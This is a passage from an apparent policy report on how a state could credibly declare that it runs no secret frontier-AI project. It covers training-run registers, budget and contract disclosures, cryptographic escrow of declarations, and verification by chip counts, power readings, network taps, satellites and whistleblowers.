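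The first premise would not hold if the state ran a second, parallel programme like the National Reconnaissance Office. To rule this out, the state can copy the 1946 Act and bind the rest of the government. The example state could promise that "no ministry, agency or armed service except the science ministry will train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, or pay anyone else to do so, at home or abroad".

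A state could still lie, but this declaration makes the lie easier to prove. Any training run by the army above the threshold would be a breach whatever its purpose, so an accuser would not have to prove that the army was building AGI.

Under this promise, the army would have to keep runs at its own site under about 59 days or ask the science ministry to carry out longer ones. It could still adapt existing models to its own data. The site would reach the lower threshold suggested earlier for that work, 10^23 FLOP, in about 14 hours, so a ban at that level would be unrealistic and registration would be enough.

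Most governments would also want an exception for emergencies. The 1946 Act required the President to renew his consent to weapons work at least once a year. A pledge could similarly require the head of government to sign any exception, renew it every year, and publicly disclose its existence within thirty days.

The promise should bind only the government. If it made the lead agency the only organization training large models, the state would have to take over private AI development and put all of it under that agency. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the US government might come close to this by using the Defense Production Act to buy up the necessary computing power, though lawyers dispute whether it could. Such a project would have a single lead agency, but it might also be the secret megaproject that the promise was meant to prevent.

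One objection to the second premise is that an army barred from building its own models could still buy them from companies, which remain free to train them. The register of training runs would already show whether a company's run had a military customer. The pledge could add that "no defence or intelligence body will receive a model, or a version of one, before the science ministry has received it". The ministry would then know about any special military version made by a private laboratory, although it would need security-cleared staff to examine it. An army could evade this rule by having the company run the model and send only the answers, so "receive" should include use over a network.

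The third premise fails if the state puts a civilian label on classified work. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, NASA repeated a CIA cover story that the aircraft had been studying the weather, even though the agency had a legal duty to inform the public. Kokotajlo's worry about a small circle of informed officials would apply just as much to a science ministry that worked this way.

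The state could list facts about each training run that no official may classify: its existence, size, sites and funders, and whether it has a military customer. The science ministry could still keep code, model parameters and security arrangements secret. To hide a run, a government would then have to publish a false entry or omit a required one, which is riskier for the officials involved than lawfully classifying a document.

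Someone inside the state must also be able to discover a breach of the pledge. The Atomic Energy Commission could inspect private laboratories that produced bomb material. A civilian lead on AI would need the right to enter the army's data centers and read their logs, so that the state had a domestic inspector even if it admitted no foreign ones. That inspector would be more credible if the head of government could not dismiss it for an awkward finding. The 1946 Act eventually gave commissioners five-year terms and let the President remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. A science minister usually has no such protection, so the example state would do better to give the inspection power to a separate board with fixed terms. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar board for a government AGI project, made up of technical experts whom Congress would empower to approve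 or refuse the training of new models.

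## Publishing the budget

A civilian agency leads a programme only if it controls the money, so the declaration would also include a budget. Almost every government already publishes a budget, but spending on frontier AI is hard to find in it. The chips may be listed under "equipment", the researchers under "salaries" and the electricity under "buildings", across the accounts of several ministries. Outsiders could then be unable to work out the total even if the state kept nothing secret.

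### What the budget would list

The declaration would list this spending in one table, with a column for each agency. The example state might publish these figures, in millions of dollars, for the year of its ninety-day training run.

| Spending | Science ministry | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing for training | 243 | 0 |
| AI chips | 94 | 31 |
| Data centers, built or leased | 60 | 20 |
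| Electricity | 15 | 5 |
| Staff | 80 | 20 |
| Models and services from private laboratories | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 532 | 226 |
| Any classified AI spending not shown above? | No | Yes, $10 million to $50 million |

The first line must match the register of training runs. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, using 100,000 of them for ninety days is worth $540 million. The register gave the science ministry's share as 60%, or $324 million. The ministry's own 15,000 chips accounted for $81 million of that, so it must have paid the company and the army the other $243 million to use theirs. If the budget showed only $100 million, somebody else had paid for much of the run, and the register listed the wrong funders.

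Purchases from private laboratories need their own budget line because they show how much an agency relies on models it did not train. In this table, the army spends twice as much on these purchases as on everything else combined, so a reader interested in military AI should look at the army's suppliers before its data center.

The state should also list long contracts in the year it signs them. Suppose it agrees in 2027 to buy power for a second 112 MW site that opens in 2029. At $80 a megawatt-hour, the contract costs about $78 million a year, or $785 million over ten years, but a budget that recorded only payments would not show any of this until 2029.

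Prices can also be misleading, since a state-owned power company could supply a military site for free, and a state-owned chip maker could sell to the army at a tenth of the market price. The budget should give quantities next to the money, such as 1,000 chips for $31 million, so that readers can spot suspiciously low prices.

The last line matters most for a pledge against a secret project. A "no" is a nil declaration. A "yes" with a range reveals little, and it stops the government from later claiming that a $3 billion project was part of the classified spending it had already admitted.

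### The biological weapons forms

The closest precedent comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, making or keeping germ weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the exchange to cover biodefence, meaning research on protection against germ weapons. Governments also report on vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, and any past offensive or defensive programmes. The returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that collects them.

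For each biodefence programme, a government is supposed to report the aims, the total funding and the source of the money. It should also report whether contractors do any of the work and, if so, what they work on and what share of the funds they receive. For each main facility, it should give the location, the laboratory floor area, the number of military and civilian staff, and the funding, including whether the defence ministry pays. An AI budget could include nearly all of the same information. The contractor details are especially useful because they show how much of the work takes place outside the government's own buildings.

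Participation is rising but far from complete. In 2024, a record 113 governments filed, about 60% of the members. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed that year's returns, so the support unit expected another record. The head of the unit told a meeting in August 2025 that 35 members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). About 67 governments met the 2025 deadline, compared with 39 in 2020. The unit has trained nearly 1,900 people since 2022, which probably explains part of the improvement.

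Training officials to prepare returns would matter less for AI, because few states have enough computing to declare, and those that do can pay for the accounting. Which states filed would also matter more than how many did. If a hundred governments filed AI budgets but the United States and China did not, the returns would cover very little of the world's frontier development. On biology, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has filed every year since 1989 and that its returns cover biodefence programmes.

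Few officials seem to read other governments' returns. The unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials responsible for the returns. Only 7% said they regularly looked at those of other countries, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. Outsiders can't read most of the returns, because about 65% of the governments filing in 2025 restricted theirs to other member states. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists restricted access and a shortage of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. The lack of readers is reason enough to make an AI budget public, because journalists and researchers will read it even if diplomats don't.

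The forms are also out of date. Members last changed them substantially in 1991 and have to agree on any revision by consensus. In August 2026 they were still negotiating how to handle changes, and Russia was pressing for its own proposal on overseas military laboratories, according to CBW Events' independent account of the talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A state that designs its own AI budget form could revise it every year, though it could also use a revision to drop a line it would rather not disclose.

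### Returns that left out the programme

The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 while it was running the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. It listed military laboratories that took part in the programme, but presented their work as defensive. Much of the rest of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, which outwardly developed civilian medicines. Western governments learned the programme's scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In its 1992 return, Russia acknowledged that offensive work had continued until March of that year.

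The biodefence funding questions did not exist until 1991, so this history doesn't show whether a budget would have exposed the programme. It probably wouldn't have, because a government prepared to describe weapons laboratories as defensive could have described their budgets the same way. The returns did leave a written record of false statements, but they were of little use until a defector explained what was missing.

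The United States also left projects out of its returns. In September 2001 The New York Times reported on three of them. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ-production plant in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, reportedly for about $1.6 million, and had run it with harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines, because Russian scientists had already made one.

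Officials said that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal, and they may have been right about the law. But a rival that discovered the Nevada plant on its own would have had trouble telling it apart from an early weapons programme, and Washington had passed up the chance to explain the plant first.

The Nevada plant was also far too cheap to notice in a defence budget. The small army research group described earlier, with 500 chips worth about $16 million, would be too. The list proposed earlier of AI research programmes should therefore also give each programme's aim, as the biodefence forms do.

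### Military spending reports

Governments have had a standard form for reporting military budgets since 1980, when the UN General Assembly set up what is now the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures. The full version breaks down spending by branch of the armed forces and by type, including personnel, procurement, construction and research. Governments can file a shorter version, and those without armed forces can file a nil return. The UN publishes the reports but does not audit them.

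About 80 governments took part in the peak years of the early 2000s. By the late 2010s fewer than 50 did in a typical year, about a quarter of the UN's members. Many of those that stopped still publish defence budgets at home, so they gain little from filling in a second form and face no penalty for skipping it. A state is more likely to keep publishing an AI budget if its own legislature requires one before approving the money.

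The form would show almost nothing about AI even if every government used it, because a training run would be counted under research and a data center under construction. An official military budget can also be false. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev said that Soviet defence spending was 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the roughly 20 billion in the official budget. Foreign analysts had rejected the official number for years but disagreed widely about the real one.

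### What an intelligence total can hide

Some governments will offer a single total for secret spending instead of a breakdown, as the United States already does for intelligence. It publishes one total for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and for strategic work at agencies such as the National Security Agency, and another for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations.

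In 2007, Congress required the national figure to be published, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI must publish it within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. The President can waive this requirement only by giving Congress an unclassified statement that disclosure would damage national security. An AI pledge could copy the waiver rule, so that a government withholding a figure would at least have to admit it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that no law requires the Pentagon to publish the military figure.

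The table shows both programmes in billions of dollars. The figures come from two ExecutiveGov articles, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, and from the two official requests for 2027.

| Fiscal year | National | Military | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
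| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

Suppose an intelligence agency secretly bought a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,250 per chip. At that price, the hidden cluster would cost about $300 million, and the example state's 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. The hidden cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP, the proposed threshold for the register, in 29 days.

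That $0.3 billion is about 0.3% of the 2026 intelligence total. Even if the building, networking and staff tripled the cost, it would be less than 1%. The total rose by $7.9 billion between 2025 and 2026, enough to buy the chips for 25 such clusters, and nobody outside the government could tell whether the government had bought even one. Renting the 10,000 chips for ninety days would cost an agency only about $54 million, close to the most that rounding a figure to the nearest $0.1 billion can hide.

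The 2027 military request is harder to interpret. It exceeds the 2026 appropriation by $19.1 billion, enough to buy about 610,000 H100s. The Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense) *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* says only that the sum is aligned with the secretary's strategic priorities and that all other details remain classified. Nothing suggests that the increase is for AI. It could pay for satellites or aircraft, but a worried rival cannot rule out chips.

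Publishing a headline total does make the very largest projects harder to hide. Chessen and Martell put the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project at about $100 billion a year, and the United States could not fit that into a $109 billion intelligence budget without nearly doubling it. The whole defence budget has more room. The request for 2027 was about $1,073 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so a project of that size would take up about 9% of it. Other governments would probably notice such a large shift in spending, although they might not learn what it was for.

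The U.S. Congress sees far more than the public does. *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence budget, leaves the details to a classified annex that legislators can consult. The Pentagon's most sensitive work takes place in special access programmes, which admit only people on an approved list, whatever their security clearance. By law, the Pentagon gives the congressional defence committees a description and cost for each of these programmes every year, and normally gives 30 days' notice before starting a new one. The defence secretary can leave a few programmes out of the full report and inform only the senior member from each party on each committee, usually eight people in all.

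A secret AI project could therefore be lawful in the United States, with a proper budget and eight informed legislators, while the public and other governments knew nothing about it. Those legislators provide some check, but they can't discuss what they learn, and they typically have few cleared staff to help them judge whether an AI system is safe. A state making the pledge would have to promise that it has no AI programme of this kind above the reporting threshold, or at least publish how many it has and roughly what they cost.

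### When companies pay

The main objection to a budget commitment is that private companies pay for most frontier AI development. A government could obtain a very powerful model while spending almost nothing, so even a complete and accurate budget might omit the most important project.

A contract with a company is the simplest way for a state to keep spending on AI development out of its published budget. A company that has spent $3 billion developing a model can sell the army a version for $150 million, because it expects to earn the rest from other customers. The budget would then record a twentieth of what the model cost. If the army promised to buy the model only once it worked, the budget would show nothing while the company was training it.

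A government can also buy influence over a company cheaply. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund took a 1% stake in the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly for about $300,000, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in return for roughly $8.9 billion, most of it in grants it had already awarded, and took no board seat. Neither deal was for a secret AI project, but they show that the price of a stake is a poor guide to the control that comes with it.

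Loan guarantees cost even less up front. If a government guarantees a $3.1 billion loan for 100,000 chips and expects to lose 5% of it, it would record a cost of about $155 million under American budget rules. The company would own the chips, and the government could ask for priority use in return for the guarantee.

Finally, a state can compel a company to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The US Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to fill government orders first. The government still pays for what it orders, but it doesn't have to pay for the years of research behind it.

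### Declaring contracts and access rights

The government can fix this by declaring what it is entitled to as well as what it spends. The example state could add four kinds of entry.

| Arrangement | What the state would declare |
|---|---|
| Contracts | Every contract with an AI developer above $10 million, including promises to buy later and purchases through a middleman |
| Ownership | Any stake in a developer, with board seats and veto rights |
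| Loans, guarantees, land and tax relief | The full amount at stake, and anything the company promised in return |
| Access rights | Any right to use a model early, hold a copy of it, direct its training or take priority on the company's chips |

The state would also report each time it used a legal power to compel a developer. Readers would learn little from a list of the powers, because most governments have some law that lets them commandeer private property in an emergency.

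Access rights are the most valuable of these entries. Suppose the example state's army pays $5 million a year for the right to take over the company's 80,000 chips on a week's notice. The contract is below the $10 million threshold and would look trivial in the budget, but it gives the army potential control of four-fifths of the country's AI computing. The threshold should therefore apply only to purchases, and the state should declare access rights whatever they cost.

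These entries are somewhat easier to check than a ministry's internal accounts because the company is involved. Its directors, lawyers and auditors would know about a large contract, and a publicly traded company normally has to tell its shareholders about anything that matters to its business. Some of these people could tell if the government's declaration was false.

National security law weakens this check. American securities rules let a company omit classified information from its public filings, and the President can authorise agency heads to exempt companies that are helping them from the duty to keep accurate books. A company with a secret contract could legally mislead its investors. The pledge would have to rule out using these exemptions to hide an arrangement that belongs in the declaration.

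Informal understandings are even harder to deal with. A minister could tell a chief executive over dinner that the army would like to see the next model first, and the chief executive could agree in the hope of winning contracts later. This would leave no document to declare or payment to trace. In a country where companies depend on official goodwill, they may treat a request as an order. The state could promise to declare any early access an agency actually received, whether or not the agency had a written right to it, but outsiders would learn of a breach only if someone at the company or the agency told them.

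The rest of the declaration would still cover the company's 80,000 chips and any large run on them, so a state that kept its budget small in this way would have to hide the military customer.

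## What may stay confidential and how others could check the rest

The detailed declaration proposed so far would help foreign governments, but parts of it would also help thieves, saboteurs and competitors. No state will publish all of it, but fewer people can check the parts it withholds. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from Oxford University, treats this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements.

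### Who sees what

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns computing power and declaring how they use it. A rival can learn from an ownership entry where the chips are, but that doesn't directly help it build a better model. A full account of use would include the model's parameters and training code, and anyone who copied those would have the model itself. A state can therefore show its site and chip entries to more people than it can show anything stored on the machines.

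| Part | Public | Shared with other governments | Shown only to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Operator, size, dates, funders, any military customer | Notice before the start | Logs and samples of the work |
| Sites | Municipality, owner, main users, power as a range | Coordinates, exact power capacity | Floor plans, meter readings |
| Chips | Ranges for each holder, exact number missing | Number of each type | Serial numbers and the location of each chip |
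| Lead agency | Legal powers, staffing, funders | Nothing further | Interviews with staff |
| Budget | Every line, with a range for classified spending | Number and aims of classified programmes | Contracts |

The public column lists what legislators and journalists need to catch a false statement. Floor plans are in the last column because they would mainly help an attacker. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reported a warning from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centers for months. The table omits model parameters, training data and users' conversations because a state can make its declaration without them.

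A government will be tempted to move embarrassing entries into a more restricted column. The pledge should fix the columns in advance and require the state to publish how many entries it has moved. A state acting alone will have nothing in the last column until it invites inspectors.

### Sealing an entry and opening it later

Some governments will not share even the middle column until they know what they will get in return. The United States has asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites early in any disarmament talks, but that list would give the United States targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit to the exact contents of its complete declaration at the start, but reveal them one piece at a time.

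The method relies on a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, turns the character "1" into a 64-character string beginning 6b86b273, and "2" into one beginning d4735e3a. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but the only known practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess it.

Suppose the example state has one military site and wants to commit to that number without revealing it yet. It publishes the hash of "1", a string beginning 6b86b273. If it later claims the number was two, a reader can hash "2", get a different string and see that the claim is false.

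But a reader could also hash 1, 2 and 3 today and find the match in less than a second. The state therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until it opens the entry. With a secure 256-bit hash, recovering the text would take around 2^256 guesses. To change its declaration later without being detected, the state would need two different texts with the same hash, and finding them would take around 2^128 attempts. Neither is feasible on any existing computer.

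Philippe and colleagues arrange the hashes in a tree so that the state can reveal one entry without revealing the rest. The example state would hash its three sites and one blank entry separately, giving four strings. It would then hash these in two pairs, hash the two results together, and publish only the final string. To reveal the military site later, the state would show that site's entry, the hash paired with it, and the hash of the other pair. A reader could recompute the final string from these and compare it with the published one, without learning anything about the other sites.

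In the full version, the tree has an entry for every point on a map grid, including the empty ones. For North Korea, with points roughly a mile apart, that means 151,200 entries for an expected 100 to 200 real sites. A rival that suspects a hidden site can name the coordinates, and the state must open the matching entry. If the entry lists a site, inspectors check it later. If the entry is blank, the state has to accept a special inspection.

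A state acting alone might not have agreed to inspections, so a blank entry would leave the rival with only the state's word that nothing is there. But if the state was hiding a site there, it would have put a specific lie in writing. The state would also have to limit these challenges, perhaps to twenty a year, or a rival could ask about all 151,200 points and map everything.

The scheme can also keep a state from rewriting its record unnoticed. Each entry includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving the number. Each new declaration can contain a hash of the previous one, so others could detect later changes to old versions. A public hash would stop the state from quietly giving different lists to different governments, because each government could check its copy against the hash.

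Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, earlier suggested this approach for warhead stocks, which most states were reluctant to declare. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops it by translating treaty rules into a scheme that lets each side challenge the other's past entries.

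A state can hash a false chip count as easily as a real one, so sealing an entry does not show that it is true. Timing is also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear disarmament. Philippe and colleagues designed the escrow to keep pace with slow diplomacy, but a large training run can finish in a month. An AI pledge would need a fixed date for opening each entry, perhaps six months after sealing. Otherwise, a state could keep the important entries closed until its project was complete.

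### Adding up the example state's year

Suppose the example state keeps nothing in its declaration confidential and every entry is true. The runs in its register total 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under half of the 1.25 × 10^27 that its chips could perform in a year. The declaration still doesn't account for the remaining 6.5 × 10^26, which would be enough for six more runs of 10^26.

The state could fill the gap by reporting how all its chips were used, measured in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so its 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year.

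| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered training runs | 421 | 48% |
| Answering users' questions | 262 | 30% |
| Small runs and experiments | 88 | 10% |
| Idle or under repair | 70 | 8% |
| Other science | 35 | 4% |

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the state could hide one by reporting those chip-hours as idle time. It could hide three more by reporting their chip-hours as time spent answering users' questions. The account is still useful because it replaces an unexplained remainder with specific claims that someone could test.

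Utilisation is also uncertain. If the chips really ran at 45%, they could perform an extra 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP over the year, more than a large run requires. Scher and Thiergart propose similar accounting for data centers, which would have to show that they had too few unverified chip-hours for a forbidden run. They warn that this is hard to show with most methods of identifying what chips are doing.

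### Checking what the state declared

Visitors can check some entries with little technology. They can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the list and install cameras to show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if the host gave access.

The host might show visitors only its most presentable site. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests preventing this through "demonstrative verification", in which a state publishes its own checking procedure and carries it out where others can watch. In the report's main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of all 300 and a sealed hash for each of the 200 empty ones.

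Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, picks which empty silo the state must open for commercial satellites to photograph. The draw takes place one day before the opening, which leaves too little time to remove a missile. After ten years, the state would have revealed only 20 empty silos.

The example state could use a lottery to choose which data center foreign visitors will enter the next day. Even its smallest site has 5,000 chips in 625 eight-chip servers, and removing or replacing many of them overnight would be difficult. This version would need people inside the building because a satellite can show that a silo is empty but not what a chip is computing.

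Electricity readings would help test the idle line, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. But a 5% error in the reading at the 112 MW site would be 5.6 MW, enough to power 4,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 73 days. Power readings are also poor at distinguishing kinds of work, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be difficult when a government is trying to deceive.

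Network taps, which copy the traffic between machines without interrupting it, can show more, because chips training a model together exchange data differently from chips answering separate questions. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps inside a data center would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the total construction cost, and suggests recording random samples because copying all the traffic would be impractical. The chips alone at the example state's largest site cost about $2.5 billion, so taps there would cost at least $5 million to $38 million. The basic hardware exists, but it is not yet secure enough for two governments that distrust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using a cluster's traffic as evidence for checking declared work, but explicitly leaves out the problem of undeclared chips.

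Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals and publishes their hashes. Inspectors then pick an interval, start from the copy saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data and see whether they reach the next copy. Small differences are normal because chips can round and add numbers in a slightly different order each time. If the result is far off, the operator did something other than what it declared.

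Repeating just 1% of the example state's ninety-day run would occupy 1,000 trusted chips for ninety days. Both governments would also have to trust that those chips could not be used to leak the code or fake the result, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Even if the repeated portion matched the original perfectly, it would show only that the declared run took place as described.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a physical restriction that would make some of these checks less necessary. The operator would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train one large model together. The example state could group the chips that spend 262 million chip-hours answering users' questions in this way, though they could still do the parts of reinforcement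 learning that don't need fast links.

### How ready the methods are

Three reports published between November 2024 and July 2025 assessed these and many other methods.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Literature review and 18 expert interviews, with a framework adapted from nuclear inspections | Five families of agreement, judged under deliberately pessimistic assumptions | Literature review and discussions with experts, built around three example goals |
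| Main finding | Six largely independent layers of checks could each cover a whole agreement | States could check rules on data-center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort | With enough political will, physical access can often replace missing technology |
| Usable soonest | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, intelligence | Agreements to pool resources for a shared goal | Inspectors counting chips |
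| Not ready | Checks through chips, network taps and power sensors | Checks on what data centers compute | Most of the methods, which need years of research |

Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues split verification into four tasks. Inspectors would check that the declared work is real, that it follows the rules, that known data centers do nothing else on a large scale, and that no large hidden data centers exist. The technical layers are already partly in use. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic, using chip features that hide each party's data from the other. Baker and colleagues still expect that a capable state could get around the technical layers until researchers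 have done much more work on them.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods will quickly reduce the computation needed. They also assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, which future treaties may have to cover. Given these assumptions, they think states can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to check even then.

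Scher and Thiergart give the shortest estimate for a specific device, a secure processor installed beside each AI chip that could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

The reports broadly agree that states can't yet rely on technology alone to check what another state's chips are computing. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports' authors overlap. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both helped write the Oxford report. The readiness estimates are expert judgements about devices that mostly don't exist yet, and Oxford's five-year estimate starts only when governments begin paying for the work.

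A declaration needs less than these reports aim for. A state that declares only the size, dates, sites and customers of a run can support much of the declaration with chip counts, meter readings and contracts.

### Finding what the state left out

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the route least likely to expose it. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false entry but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the state would build a hidden site. The whole system would then be roughly 30% effective, and better checks at declared sites would not change that.

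*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the suspected state. Some depend on access to its buildings and others on rules about its hardware. A state that makes a declaration alone may grant neither, which leaves other states with national technical means, meaning their own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. Researchers and journalists can also contribute.

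The best-known public inventory of AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits and company documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the listed facilities hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, well-documented sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden.

Outsiders could not now use a public map to confirm that a state's list of data centers is complete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that sites below 100 MW are easier to miss and could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. Even a perfect analysis of a building might not reveal who was using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as one independent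 source to combine with others.

Whether a satellite can identify a site depends most on the site's size. The table shows the judgements in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues alongside the cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. It adds how long each site would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| AI chips (H100-equivalents) | Scher and colleagues' judgement | What a satellite would see | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
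|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | A very large cooling plant | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably findable | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years |

The second column is expert opinion and isn't based on measured success rates. A little evidence supports the line around 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. None of those data centers was deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to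 100,000 chips.

The example state's 5,000-chip military site draws only 7 MW, below the size at which the classifier worked. The site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months. A secret project limited to smaller runs might go unseen, but one trying to match the largest commercial runs would need more chips and would be easier to find.

Smaller sites are also harder to pick out because there are so many ordinary data centers of similar size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If analysts wrongly flagged 5% of the buildings they examined, they would have at most 66 false alarms among the large data centers, but up to 1,500 if they included the small ones. A complete list of declared sites would let analysts set those aside and concentrate on the rest.

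Splitting a project among many small sites makes each one harder to see but gives investigators more chances to find one. If ten sites each had an independent 20% chance of discovery, investigators would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. That figure would be lower if the same method of concealment hid them all. Unusual locations also have drawbacks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised building on land, partly because the construction would be conspicuous.

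Chip records also limit what a state could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. They estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is about ten times the example state's whole stock, so the limit is of little use yet. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to find the older hidden ones only once.

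People who know about a hidden project may be the best source on it, as they were when the Soviet Union filed false returns on its biological activities. The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 500 people knew and each had a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 63%. With 50 people, it would be under 10%. The 0.2% is illustrative, and a government can lower the real figure by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness.

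These figures are far from a tested model of how likely a covert AI project is to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten come closer than the three earlier reports by identifying the size at which each detection method starts to fail, but they do not calculate an overall probability of detection. A government would need that probability to know how much to rely on another state's declaration.

### Whether an unchecked declaration is worth having

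Sceptics can argue that a declaration nobody can check is worthless, or even harmful, because it may reassure people who ought to worry. They can also argue that an honest government would publish its weaknesses while a dishonest one published whatever suited it. Patton and Podvig accept part of this, noting that voluntary openness works only as well as others trust the state offering it, since that state chooses what to show. Other governments can also refuse an invitation to look.

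Their best historical example is the pair of unilateral pledges that the United States and Russia made in 1991 and 1992 to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, with no arrangement for checking. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so, because its military planning and purchasing are open enough for outsiders to tell. They think Russia probably did too, but are much less confident. Since the promises were similar, the difference in confidence came mostly from what outsiders could learn about each country without the pledge. Outsiders would probably believe an American AI declaration more readily than a Chinese one for the same reason, since they can test American statements about military work more easily.

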